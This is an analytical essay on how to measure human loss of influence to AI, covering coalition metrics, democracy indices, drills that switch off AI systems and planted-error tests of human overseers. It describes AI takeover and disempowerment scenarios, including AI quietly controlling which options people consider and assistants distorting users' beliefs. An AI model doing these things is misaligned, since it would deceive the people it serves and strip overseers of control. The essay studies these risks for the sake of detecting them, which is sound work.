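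Three proposed metrics describe how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The next table applies these ideas to an invented five-member council.

| How the council decides | Minimal decisive coalitions | Size of each | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five people | 10 | 3 | All people |
| Majority of three people, after two lose their seats | 3 | 2 | All people |
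| Majority of three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | Only one of the ten is all human |
| One person decides | 1 | 1 | A person |
| All five people must agree | 1 | 5 | All people |
| One AI system decides | 1 | 1 | An AI system |

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI could reduce human agency, and the council can illustrate each. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions, as when two members lose their seats. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide. The council with two AI systems has the same number and size of minimal coalitions as the original, but people can now pass a proposal without AI support only if all three agree. Of the three metrics, only composition changes.

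The remaining mechanism is agenda control, in which AI determines which options people consider. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded. Five people could still vote, and a table of coalitions based on the voting rules would look the same as before. To detect the loss, a researcher would have to include the missing options among the choices the council ought to be able to make.

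People have controlled one another's agendas in this way for centuries. Under a law of 1494, the Irish Parliament could pass only bills that the English king and his council had approved in advance, and the restriction largely remained until 1782. In a count of the votes cast in Dublin, every decisive coalition would have consisted only of members of the Irish Parliament.

### Absolute monarchy and unanimity

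In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the end state of the erosion of human agency is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. They suggest monitoring how far a society is from that state, but some very old forms of government also fit the description.

An absolute monarch can settle any question alone. A coalition is decisive exactly when it includes the monarch, so the only minimal decisive coalition is the monarch alone. *Impossibility in Belief Merging (2016)*, which studies how to combine the beliefs of several agents, uses the standard term "dictator" for the sole member of such a coalition.

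Unanimity rule also meets the description. If a proposal passes only when everybody supports it, the whole group is the only minimal decisive coalition, and it is decisive for every choice. *Graph Aggregation* (2016), a mathematical study of ways to combine several people's networks of relations into one, describes the general pattern. A rule is oligarchic, meaning that one set of people can decide for everyone, if the winning coalitions are that set and every larger set that contains it. The set may contain one person, nine notables or the entire population.

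On the standard definitions, the end state includes both the rule that gives power to one person and the rule that gives everyone a veto. The model could exclude both by adding a condition, such as requiring that the coalition contain no humans. Without such a condition, seventeenth-century France under Louis XIV would count as having reached the end state, at least according to its own theory of royal power.

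The other metrics separate these cases. The size of the minimal coalition distinguishes a monarchy, where it is one person, from unanimity, where it is everybody. The coalition's composition shows whether the monarch is a human or an AI system. Only composition makes this a model of AI taking over from people, since human rulers had produced the other patterns long before AI.

A larger minimal coalition isn't always better for its members. From 1652 a single deputy could end a session of the Polish parliament by objecting, and foreign powers later paid deputies to do so. This veto often left the parliament unable to act. Five people can vote yes or no in 32 ways, of which 16 pass a proposal under majority rule and only one passes it under unanimity. On the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, the five have a total power of about 1.9 under majority rule and 0.3 under unanimity, compared with 1 for a sole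 ruler. Coleman was addressing this problem when he wrote about the power of a collectivity to act.

Counting humans and machines also doesn't describe a coalition's composition in enough detail. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions. If the minimum were one human in every decisive coalition, the owner with 90 units could meet it alone. If a researcher instead recorded each member's class, sex, race or nationality, the same metric would show that the British coalitions governing India in 1910 contained no Indian peasants.

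Social choice theory itself offers some support for such an extension. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, the field's most famous result, shows that only a dictatorship can meet a few reasonable-looking conditions at once when a group ranks three or more options. The proof does not involve AI, so one member can be decisive even in a purely human group. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that most theorists now study which conditions to relax. It also reports Fabienne Peter's argument that social choice theory can become more useful for evaluating policy if it includes more information, such as information about inequalities between people.

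### Rules on paper and support in practice

Whether a monarch decides alone depends on whether one counts legal authority or the support needed to use it. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2020), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, distinguish two groups in any state. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. If a ruling party rigs elections held under universal suffrage, the selectorate may include every adult while the winning coalition is a few hundred officers and officials.

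According to selectorate theory, leaders emphasize effective public policy more as the winning coalition grows. The logic resembles Lizzeri and Persico's sewer example, in which a large electorate makes it too expensive to pay voters one by one. The size of the winning coalition has varied enormously in history, so unlike H, it can be used to distinguish a military dictatorship from a democracy.

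It also shows why control by a single decisive person has not been irreversible in human history. In early 1917, Russia's fundamental laws still described Nicholas II as an autocrat. When soldiers in the capital joined the protesters and his generals advised him to go, he abdicated within days. His minimal coalition had included the army, even though on paper he was its only member.

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why an end state with AI in control could be different. AI systems would have to choose to return power, people might have lost the skills to govern without them, and removing AI from so many institutions could be very costly. All three depend on who is in the coalition and what everyone else can do, not on there being only one coalition. To detect the change, he would track trends such as how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to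 decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to test how new models affect human decision-making. Like most of Kulveit and colleagues' metrics, these measures can't distinguish between societies that existed before computers.

### Four averages of the same democracy scores

The same issue arises in real data. Nord and colleagues score every country on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections as well as the rights and checks on government that define a liberal democracy. They then average the scores in four ways, each weighting countries differently.

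| Weight | What counts equally | Peak | Fall from the peak by 2025 | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every country | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Back to 1995 |
| Population | Every person | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Back to 1978 |
| Territory | Every square kilometre | Not given | Not given | Back to 1989 |
| GDP | Every dollar of output | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

The country average now works out to about 0.37 and the population-weighted average to about 0.27. A journalist could use the same scores to report, correctly, that democracy has gone back 30 years or that it has gone back 47 years. The country average describes the typical state, while the population-weighted average counts India more heavily than Timor-Leste.

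If a country with 18% of the world's people, roughly India's share, falls by 0.3 on the index, the population-weighted average drops by about 0.05. The unweighted average over 179 countries drops by less than 0.002, which small improvements in a few island states could cancel. Something similar has happened in East Asia and the Pacific, where the country average has been fairly stable since the mid-2000s but the population-weighted average has declined to its 1998 level. This is because Fiji and Timor-Leste became more democratic while Indonesia and the Philippines became less so.

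Weighting countries by territory is the hardest choice to justify in a study of influence, because land doesn't have preferences. Russia, for example, covers about a ninth of the world's land but has less than 2% of its people. Nord and colleagues attribute the decline on the territory-weighted measure to the loss of democracy in several very large countries, including Argentina, India, Russia and the United States.

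Weighting by GDP measures how much of the world's economic power lies in democracies. Much like Fetter's votes by the penny, it gives more weight to an American than to an Indian because the American produces more. The GDP-weighted average peaked at 0.60 in 2000, far above the population-weighted peak, because the richest countries were mostly democratic. Nord and colleagues attribute its sharp fall between 2024 and 2025 to the United States, which has only about 4% of the world's people but a much larger share of its output.

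A weighted average can also fall when no country becomes less democratic. Suppose democracies score 0.8 and produce 75% of the world's output, while autocracies score 0.1 and produce the rest. The GDP-weighted average is 0.625. If the autocracies' economies grow faster until they produce 45% of output, the average drops to 0.485, a fall of 22%, even though no country's score has changed. China's economic growth since 2000 probably explains part of the actual decline. Faster population growth in autocracies has a similar effect on the population-weighted average.

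Nord and colleagues describe the population-weighted figure as the experience of the average citizen, but it is a mean, so it can change when the median person's situation does not. Suppose 40% of humanity lives in countries scoring 0.1, 20% in countries scoring 0.3 and 40% in countries scoring 0.8. The mean is 0.42, and the median person's country scores 0.3. If the most democratic countries fall from 0.8 to 0.5, the mean drops to 0.30, but the median person's country still scores 0.3.

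Each of the four weights gives everyone in a country the same score, so none of them shows differences in influence within a country. The index also combines several kinds of institution, so equal scores can hide large differences in those institutions. V-Dem estimates that democracy in the United States in 2025 was back at its level of 1965, the year of the Voting Rights Act. In 2025, V-Dem's score for congressional checks on the president fell by a third, while its scores for elections remained stable. In 1965, Congress was a much stronger check, but most Black adults in Mississippi had only just gained a realistic chance to register to vote.

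## Should an indicator follow the median person, the elite or humanity as a whole?

The right group to follow depends on which loss of influence a researcher wants to detect. A researcher who fears that no human will still be able to correct events needs an indicator for humanity as a whole, while one who fears that a few people will control everyone else needs an indicator for the median person. An indicator for the elite has the narrower use of testing whether even the most powerful people can still change what happens.

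### Humanity as a whole

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) considers a scenario in which AI systems seize power and disempower humans. How people shared power beforehand matters little afterwards, because none of them has any. While some humans still govern, others can petition, threaten or replace them. Opponents of slavery petitioned Parliament in 1833, for example, but they would have had nobody to petition if no human had been able to change the law.

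The human share of all influence is a poor measure of this ability to correct things, since it was 100% in every year before AI existed. Drills would measure it better. Hospitals already practise working on paper in case their computers fail. Regulators could similarly ask electricity grids, payment networks and ports to switch off their AI systems without warning and record whether staff keep the service running. The share of services that pass could start to drop well before people lost control altogether.

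However, a drill doesn't show who gives the orders. If a dictator ran the police, courts and factories through AI, and loyal engineers could switch every system off, the country would pass. A reader's comment on the online essay *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* treats this kind of outcome as the main danger. The commenter expects AI to greatly increase the imbalance of power between people, and so to bring more of the cruelty that such imbalances have led to in the past. On this view, good policies spread the power that comes from AI instead of concentrating it, but an indicator for humanity as a whole doesn't measure how power is distributed among people.

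### The median person

An indicator for the median person fits political equality, because everyone counts once in the ranking. Nord and colleagues weight their democracy scores by population for a similar reason. Democracy is rule by the people, so the amount of democracy in the world arguably depends on how many people enjoy it. They don't think progress in small countries makes up for decline in large ones. The median also has an advantage over their weighted average, because a few extremely powerful people can't pull it up.

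But an indicator that follows the median person also barely reflects what happens to small minorities. In November 2015 Myanmar held its first openly contested general election in 25 years, and the opposition won easily. The median adult there clearly gained influence. But earlier that year, the government had cancelled the identity cards that had allowed many Rohingya, a Muslim minority of about a million people, to vote in 2010. The Rohingya made up roughly 2% of the population, so their loss of influence could not move the median.

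The median is also a bad starting point in periods when it was close to zero. Suppose a measure of influence runs from 0 to 1, with an error of 0.05 either way. If the median person's score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the change is six times the error. A fall from 0.06 to 0.03 is proportionally the same, and could be the difference between a village that can bargain with its landlord and one that can't. But that fall is smaller than the error, so researchers couldn't distinguish it from noise. An indicator that starts in 1800 would record the later gains of ordinary people well, but it would be almost useless for detecting a further loss from that level.

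### One world median or many national ones?

Everyone in the world could go into a single ranking, or each country could have its own. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose 20% of humanity lives in country A, where everyone scores 0.8 for influence, 60% in country B, where everyone scores 0.3, and 20% in country C, where everyone scores 0.1. The world median is 0.3. If A's score then halves, a fifth of humanity has lost half its influence, but the world median is still 0.3. If C's population instead grows until it makes up more than half of humanity, the world median drops to 0.1 although nobody has lost influence.

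A world ranking also requires comparing a Kenyan's influence over Kenya's government with a Norwegian's over Norway's. Dahl's objection to comparing power across domains is weaker for a ranking of people under the same government.

National medians therefore seem the better choice. A researcher can summarise them in one number for the world, the share of humanity living in countries where the median has fallen. In the example, this share would be 20% after A's decline and zero after C's growth. National medians leave out influence across borders, such as that of the Lancashire cotton industry over Indian taxes, which would need a separate measure.

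### The case for following the worst-off

An indicator could also follow the people with the least influence. This would borrow from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that economic inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. (He did not apply this rule to the vote, because he wanted basic political liberties to be equal.) People with no influence have the least protection, because officials can mistreat them without losing votes, taxes or irreplaceable workers. In 2017, for example, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh while the government elected in 2015 was in office.

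The lowest score in a large society is nearly always zero, because every country has prisoners, stateless people or undocumented workers with almost no say. An indicator based on the minimum would therefore not change even if the number of these people doubled.

A headcount avoids this problem. Just as statisticians count the people living below a poverty line, they could count the adults who have no legal vote in the country where they live. In the United States, for example, about four million citizens could not vote in 2024 because of a criminal conviction. But a headcount misses losses among people who stay above the line. If AI halved everyone's influence without changing electoral law, the number of people without a vote would stay the same. A headcount therefore works better as a supplement to the median than as a replacement.

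### The elite

One reason to follow the elite is that if they failed to control AI, human control would have failed at its strongest point. If a president orders the military to switch off an AI system and the system keeps running, an ordinary citizen is unlikely to do better. The elite are also practical to track, because heads of state and large owners are few and their offices keep records of what they ordered and what happened next.

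Even powerful leaders have never had all their orders carried out. The political scientist Richard Neustadt reported Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened. Civil servants can delay a leader's orders, allies can refuse them, and courts can overrule them. A researcher would have to compare the share of orders carried out today with the share before AI, because a comparison with perfect obedience would make every past government look disempowered.

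When an elite loses influence, everybody else sometimes gains it. No British monarch has vetoed a bill since 1708. An indicator that followed kings and queens would show a collapse in influence, even though their power had passed to ministers and, much later, to voters. An indicator should follow whoever has the most influence at the time rather than a fixed list of titles.

If leaders can still change outcomes, then some humans have control. But if leaders fail this test, that doesn't prove humanity as a whole has lost control, because other people might still be able to change outcomes. Nicholas II could no longer command his army in 1917, yet the soldiers and workers in his capital could bring down his government. Similarly, technicians at a power station might be able to cut the electricity to a data centre that a president can no longer control. A failure by the elite would still be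 extremely alarming.

The larger weakness of an indicator for the elite is timing, because it would improve for years if AI concentrated influence, as when one owner took 90 units in the invented society of 100 people.

### Would ordinary people or leaders lose influence first?

The answer depends on whether AI first replaces people's work or their judgment. If it replaces their work, ordinary people are the first to lose, because their implicit influence disappears while owners and rulers gain from no longer needing them.

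If AI replaces judgment, leaders could lose influence early. A defence minister has more decisions than she can check, and her rivals benefit if she is slow, so she has a strong reason to accept what an AI system recommends. After a few years she may be signing documents that she can't evaluate. A cleaner in the same city would notice no change in his job or his vote, although his vote would have less effect if the politicians he helps to elect no longer decide much.

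A minister who relies on AI can usually go back to human advisers while there are still some to hire, but a worker whose job has gone can't simply decide to take it back. This makes ordinary people more likely to suffer the first lasting loss of influence, though that is a guess about how organisations will behave. In fields where speed decides the outcome, such as financial trading or missile defence, the people in charge may give up real control before AI has replaced many workers.

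One elite can also lose influence to another. In 1800 English landowners dominated Parliament, owned the most valuable property in the country and could see the first factories being built. Most of the new industrial fortunes still went to other people, and by 1900 cheap imported grain had reduced the value of the landowners' land. Today's politicians and owners could similarly lose influence to the people who control AI systems, even while "the elite" as a category did very well. Reporting officials and owners separately would therefore be useful.

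### Experts' ratings of who holds power

Few instruments measure how influence is distributed within a country. The most extensive comes from V-Dem, which asks experts how much political power depends on wealth, gender and social group. Our World in Data's *Equality of political power across social groups score* (2025) defines social groups by caste, ethnicity, language, race, region or religion, but not by sexual orientation or economic class.

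WeSISpedia's *Power distributed by socioeconomic position*, a page on a University of Bremen site, reproduces the five possible answers to the question on wealth. At 0, the wealthy have a virtual monopoly on power. At 1, people of average income have little say and poorer people essentially none. At 2, both groups have some influence, but only on issues that matter less to the wealthy. At 3, people of average income have almost as much influence as the wealthy, and the poor have a significant amount. At 4, power is more or less equal.

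The wording suits a baseline for the median person unusually well because it describes people of average income separately. The table shows how the world's population was distributed along each of the three scales in 2017, where 0 means a monopoly and 4 means equality.

| Rating | By wealth | By social group | By gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 20.3% | 28.8% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 37.5% | 72.8% |
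| 3 | 14.3% | 26.9% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 0.1% |

The median person lived in a country rated 2 on all three. *State of the world 2017* (Lührmann et al., 2018) describes the same pattern, reporting that men and wealthy groups had a strong hold on power in countries with 86% of the world's population. A rating of 2 for wealth resembles the position of Black voters in Alabama around 1970, who had a better chance of influencing school grants than contested national bills.

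*Democracy for All?* (Lührmann, Dahlum and colleagues, 2018) found that exclusion by wealth had worsened continuously since the 1970s. Between 2007 and 2017, six countries became significantly more equal on this measure and 14 became significantly less equal. Lindberg found that 18 European countries, 53% of those he studied, became significantly less equal between 1993 and 2017. *Poor and powerless* (2018), which covers up to 136 countries from 1981 to 2011, found that the rich hold more political power over the poor where incomes are more unequal. This evidence is weaker if the measure of power comes from experts, who may know that a country has very rich people and assume they run it.

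One expert's "somewhat" may be another's "weakly", so V-Dem has some experts rate several countries, as well as descriptions of imaginary ones, to see how each expert uses the scale. Its statistical model then adjusts for these differences and gives more weight to experts who tend to agree with the others. This works well for individual quirks, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the experts share. If all the experts on a country have read the same histories, and those histories relied on the letters and memoirs of the powerful, the experts could agree about farm workers and still be wrong.

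Separate teams coded V-Dem's data for the years up to 1920 and the years since 1900, and V-Dem's *Cautionary notes* warn that a change in a series that spans both periods may not reflect a real change in a country's politics.

Our World in Data's *Equal access to power index* (2026) presents a V-Dem index that combines ratings of how equally power is distributed by wealth, social group and gender into one score from 0 to 1. The data usefully go back to 1789, but in the combined score a gain for women can offset a loss for the poor. On average across countries, power has become more equal between men and women since the 1970s, while its distribution between rich and poor has hardly changed. A researcher studying the median person should use the three ratings separately.

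Counting who sits in parliament involves less judgment. The World Inequality Lab documents a long decline in the share of working-class members in the parliaments of France, Britain and the United States. Such counts can go back as far as records of members' occupations do. But they show only who holds office, so they would have missed most of the influence that Black voters in the American South gained after 1965.

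### Conversations with an AI assistant

V-Dem's ratings can show that ordinary people have lost influence, but not whether AI contributed. *Who's in Charge?* looks at how AI affects the people who use it. It analyses about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. It describes a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. In the paper's example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly persuade them that the land is scrub, push them to put economic needs above a forest they care about, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

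Another AI model rated each conversation for its potential to cause such harm, because a transcript rarely reveals what the user did afterwards. Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The rate of moderate and severe cases rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this finding comes from conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

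*Who's in Charge?* counts people as empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values, so its figures don't measure influence over a government or an economy. The paper points out that the same person could be a prisoner at one time and a millionaire at another, and be empowered in both situations. By that definition, an enslaved person who understood their position and followed their own values as far as the overseer allowed would also count as empowered. The definition is sensible for judging an assistant, because an assistant can mislead a user but can't free a prisoner, but it is the wrong one for a baseline of influence. The paper itself distinguishes what it measures from gradual disempowerment, which it calls more permanent, structural and pervasive.

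The sample doesn't match any of the reference groups. People who use one company's consumer product don't represent the world's median adult, and the data don't identify any ministers or chief executives among them. There is also no figure from before AI for comparison, because nobody knows how often friends, priests and newspapers gave people bad advice. The method could still be valuable if an organisation applied it to its own leaders, because a minister with distorted beliefs affects far more people than a private user does.

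### Using AI without losing influence

Most of the metrics in *Gradual Disempowerment* measure how much AI does. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, explains why that can mislead. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, the amount of AI-written code is the same whether they have lost control of their software or are getting far more of what they want from it.

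The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. It also proposes checking whether people can predict what a system will do, because control without understanding does little to empower them. A remote control for the universe would not empower someone who didn't know what the buttons did. An artist who can carry out a particular vision is empowered, while one who types prompts and picks the best result is closer to a curator.

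The paper also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered. In the Claude data, however, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them remained satisfied. Self-reports may therefore miss disempowerment in the people who have been most successfully misled.

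The post's most practical idea is to test whether overseers are rubber-stamping recommendations by slipping bad ones in among the real ones and recording how many the overseer flags. One reader replied that this would mainly find the failures testers expect, and would miss overseers who act too late or who notice an error but do nothing because they fear legal liability. The objection is sound, but testers can partly address it by also recording whether the decision changed.

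### Three figures and how to read them

A small set of indicators could report each level separately. Only the last quantity in this table exists today.

| Level | Quantity | Starting period |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity as a whole | Share of essential services that keep running when staff switch off the AI without warning | The last year before each service came to rely on AI |
| Elite | Share of planted errors that leaders catch and reverse in AI advice, divided by the share in advice from human staff | The present, while leaders still use both |
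| Median person | Share of humanity in countries that V-Dem rates 3 or 4 for power by wealth | The 1970s |

The starting periods differ because the levels peaked at different times. All services ran without AI until recently, so the first figure starts at 100%. The second figure needs no historical archive because it compares AI advice with human advice on similar questions. If leaders reverse 60% of planted errors in their staff's advice and 30% of the same kinds of error in AI advice, the score is 0.5. Leaders who never read their briefings would do equally badly on both and score close to 1, which is correct because AI would not be why they lack control.

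The third figure was about 14% in 2017. The 1970s are a better starting point for it than 1800 or 1900 because most colonies had become independent by then and V-Dem's experts report a decline by wealth since. An earlier baseline would be so low that a large loss could still look like progress. The number of adults without a vote should appear beside this figure so that the total doesn't hide a minority's exclusion.

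Measures of influence for the median person, the elite and humanity as a whole should not be averaged. A fall larger than the measurement error is a loss at that level, even if influence at another level has risen. The next table shows how to read cases where the three measures move in different directions.

| Services | Leaders | Median person | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Falls | Influence is moving from ordinary people to other humans |
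| Steady | Falls | Steady | Leaders are approving decisions they don't control, but people could still take over |
| Falls | Steady | Steady | Votes and orders still work, but people depend on AI to carry them out |
| Falls | Falls | Steady or rises | Human control is failing, whatever the ratings of equality show |

When the figures differ in how urgent a response seems, the drills should come first, because people who have forgotten how to run a power grid may not be able to relearn it in a crisis. This order doesn't imply that the drills matter more. A fall for the median person should count even if the other two figures don't fall, since waiting for leaders to lose control as well would miss the case where they gain it.

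The first reading also requires evidence that AI caused the fall in the median figure. A military coup would lower that figure even without AI, so a researcher would have to check whether it fell further where governments and firms had replaced more people with AI. The set leaves out culture almost entirely, since none of its quantities would measure a change in who writes the songs and stories that people grow up with. The second figure would be hardest to collect in governments where a few people hold the most power, because leaders would have to agree to be tested.

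## Does the unequal past weaken the warning about AI?

An indicator can show that people have lost influence, but not how bad the loss is. People who agree that influence was always unequal still draw very different conclusions about the warning from Kulveit and colleagues. The table sets out four of these conclusions and their premises. Only the argument for a benign decline is reassuring.

| Position | Premise about the past | Premise about AI | Conclusion |
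|---|---|---|---|
| Benign decline | Groups such as the aristocracy lost relative power without disaster | Humans would keep their property and legal rights as AI gained power | Losing influence could be harmless, or even good |
| Unhealthy start | Institutions already neglected most people | The same institutions have to manage AI | The loss began before AI and will be harder to stop |
| Recent gains | Ordinary people gained influence because states and firms needed them | AI removes that need | Ordinary people's influence is what AI threatens most |
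| Rule by a few | Even dictators needed many people to cooperate | AI could replace those people | A few humans could rule everyone else |

### Could humans decline like the English aristocracy?

Matthew Barnett argued that a decline in humans' relative power could be benign in a January 2025 comment on the forum post where Kulveit and colleagues shared their paper. He wrote that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people think it was bad when this happened to the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Similarly, he argued, humans could trade with AI systems that have different goals, and both could benefit. Barnett added that AI systems may be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally, so their gains could matter too.

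The comment builds on views he published in 2024. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts, he predicts that even AI systems with their own goals would seek legal rights and earn property through work instead of overthrowing governments. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he objects that "disempowerment" could describe a world where humans receive less than 1% of all income but live very well. This is at least arithmetically possible, since if the economy grew a thousandfold while humans' share of income fell from 100% to 1%, humans would have ten times as much income as before.

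Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, instead uses the aristocracy as a warning. Despite their early advantages, landowners fell behind industrialists because new kinds of capital grew much faster than land. Suppose landowners start with 90% of a country's wealth and industrialists with 10%, and the landowners' wealth grows by 1% a year while the industrialists' grows by 5%. After 100 years, the landowners are 2.7 times as rich as before but own only about 16% of the total.

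Investors can try to avoid this by buying a share of everything, but Millidge points out that most growth comes from new firms, which outsiders often can't invest in early. Owners also can't capture all the value their property helps to create. If someone rents computing power to three AI businesses that value it at $10, $20 and $30, the owner earns the most by charging them all the same price of $20. Two businesses pay, the owner earns $40, and the business that values the computing power at $30 keeps $10 of value that it can invest.

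Barnett can accept all of this, because the landowners in the example still became richer. It is less clear whether real aristocrats became richer. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that, as far as he understood, English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. However, TLIO's *The UK's 50 biggest landowners revealed* repeats a magazine's claim that the aristocracy still owns a third of Britain.

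One reader of Millidge's essay observed that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the survivors and leaves out the French royal family, the Qing dynasty and Native American chiefs. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles, far more than the families who still live off their land. The English aristocracy is one of the gentler cases, so it can show that a peaceful decline is possible but not that it is likely.

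### Would humans have an aristocrat's protections?

When another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what humans would have to trade, Barnett compared them to retired people, who live on savings, investments or welfare without working. He also argued that the law protects each person today even though any one person is far weaker than the rest of society. Turner doubted that the comparison would hold for AI much more capable than humans, since chimpanzees could not have used a legal system to keep people out of their forests. He added that AI systems would eventually own nearly everything if they earned higher returns than humans.

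Workers have their own reasons to support pensions, since they expect to grow old and many have elderly parents. AI systems would have no such reason to protect humans, which weakens the comparison with retired people. The next table lists several protections that English aristocrats had and what might replace them.

| What protected English aristocrats | Possible equivalent for humans | Weakness |
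|---|---|---|
| Seats in the House of Lords, which could veto most laws until 1911 | Humans keep the final say over laws | Officials may depend on AI to write and enforce them |
| Industrialists who also wanted secure property | AI systems that own property and want it secure | The law could protect AI property but not human property |
| Land that people needed for food, housing and coal | Ownership of land, data centres or AI companies | Half the world's adults own only 2% of its wealth |
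| The chance to earn a living in the new economy | Work that AI can't do as well or as cheaply | There may be very little of it |

Barnett's best argument is that humans and AIs would share an interest in secure property. If a government seized human property, AIs that own property might fear that theirs would be next. But legal systems have often protected one group's property while taking another's. In 1887 Congress began dividing Native American reservations into individual plots and opening the rest to settlers. By 1934 Native Americans had lost about 90 million of their 138 million acres, even though American law generally protected property well.

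Owners can also lose property through taxes. In Britain, the top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 80% in 1949, and many families sold their land. Duvenaud imagines a future government deciding that a few humans are wasting an acre of land whose energy could support millions of artificial minds. He points out that property taxes already push some older people out of houses larger than they need.

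Wealth alone would not protect rich humans from this. *Property and Political Power* (Claassen, 2021) discusses Jeffrey Winters's argument that oligarchs in nominal democracies no longer defend their property themselves but rely on the state's bureaucracy to do it. That arrangement works only while the people or machines running the bureaucracy enforce the oligarchs' claims.

The analogy is weaker still for everyone else, because it compares all of humanity to an aristocracy when most people own very little. A bankrupt aristocrat could get a job, but if AI did nearly all work more cheaply than people, a person without property would depend entirely on charity or the state.

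Barnett's moral argument also depends on whether AI systems have interests that matter. The decline of the aristocracy seems acceptable largely because millions of other people gained. If AI systems feel nothing and want nothing, there may be no similar gain to set against humanity's loss. A piece in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, takes the middle view that people should aim for a handover to the right kind of AI and worry mainly about handing over to the wrong kind. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, however, says that humans would be unlikely to survive long after losing control.

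### Was the starting point ever healthy?

A critic can also reject the premise that economies and governments are "fairly aligned" with people. Gilens and Page found that American policy followed the preferences of affluent citizens far more closely than those of average citizens, though other political scientists dispute how much this proves. Institutions that already neglect most people may be unable to stop AI from making the neglect worse. The public may also be less able to notice, since the share of American adults with the weakest reading skills rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023.

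The warning requires only that AI would reduce whatever influence people still have, so an unequal past doesn't refute it. Duvenaud himself thinks human control over governments is already very weak in many ways. He gives North Korea as the obvious case, but says people in the West don't have much control over their governments either.

A poor starting point could bring the loss forward, as a simple model shows. Suppose people start with 60 units of influence and AI removes five each year. People use their remaining influence to win some back, at a rate of one unit for every 15 they hold:

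next year's influence = this year's influence − 5 + (this year's influence / 15)

In the first year they lose five units and recover four. Each year after that they have less influence to fight with, so they recover less, and they reach zero after about 25 years. If they start with half as much influence, 30 units, they reach zero after about eight years, a reduction of about two-thirds. If they start with more than 75 units, they recover more than they lose and never decline.

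The numbers are invented, but they show why the phrase "fairly aligned" matters. Existing institutions might cope with AI if democracies are healthy enough to correct themselves. Otherwise, reforms that depend on voters noticing a problem and politicians responding may fail, and governments would need to prepare earlier. The model also assumes that influence helps people regain influence, but a sudden crisis could provoke resistance from people who had seemed powerless.

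Evidence of recent decline can also rest on an unequal baseline. Critics of American media often point to 1987, when regulators abolished the Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover public issues and present opposing views. The doctrine began in 1949, and most Black Southerners could not vote for its first 16 years. American institutions may have become worse at informing the public since then, but many Americans were much worse off at the start of that period than they are now.

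### Is ordinary people's influence a historical exception?

The description of the January 2026 interview *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* says that democracy might be "a brief historical blip". In the interview, Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth. ["Life can only get so bad when you're needed,"]() he says. His host, Rob Wiblin, adds that countries which shared power with their people gained productivity and military strength, so competition favoured democracy.

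AI could reverse that advantage. If machines did the work and the fighting, a government would gain little by educating its citizens or letting them move freely. Duvenaud also expects people without jobs to have more time and more reason to protest, since their income would depend on what they could persuade the government to pay them. Today most protesters have to go back to work. A government facing millions of permanent activists might restrict their freedoms to stay in control.

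Duvenaud's explanation of democracy's rise is too simple as history. India gave every adult the vote when most of them couldn't read, so an educated workforce doesn't explain that decision. China has grown rapidly since 1978 without competitive national elections. Enslaved people in the American South were essential to the economy but had no vote.

His prediction could hold even if this explanation is wrong, because AI could also weaken other causes of wider suffrage. If elites shared power because they feared revolt, as Acemoglu and Robinson argue, automated police could reduce that fear. If governments extended the vote to reward men for fighting, they would have less reason to reward citizens once drones did the fighting. AI would pose less of a threat if politicians extended the vote to get better public services or because values had changed, since those reasons don't depend on ordinary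 people being useful.

Rights can also outlast the need that helped create them. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, but neither took the vote away from those it no longer drafted. Retired people are an even better example. Nearly a fifth of people in rich countries are over 65, and most of them no longer work, yet politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. But these governments still needed most adults as workers and taxpayers, and no democracy has yet had to survive when it could do without nearly all of its citizens.

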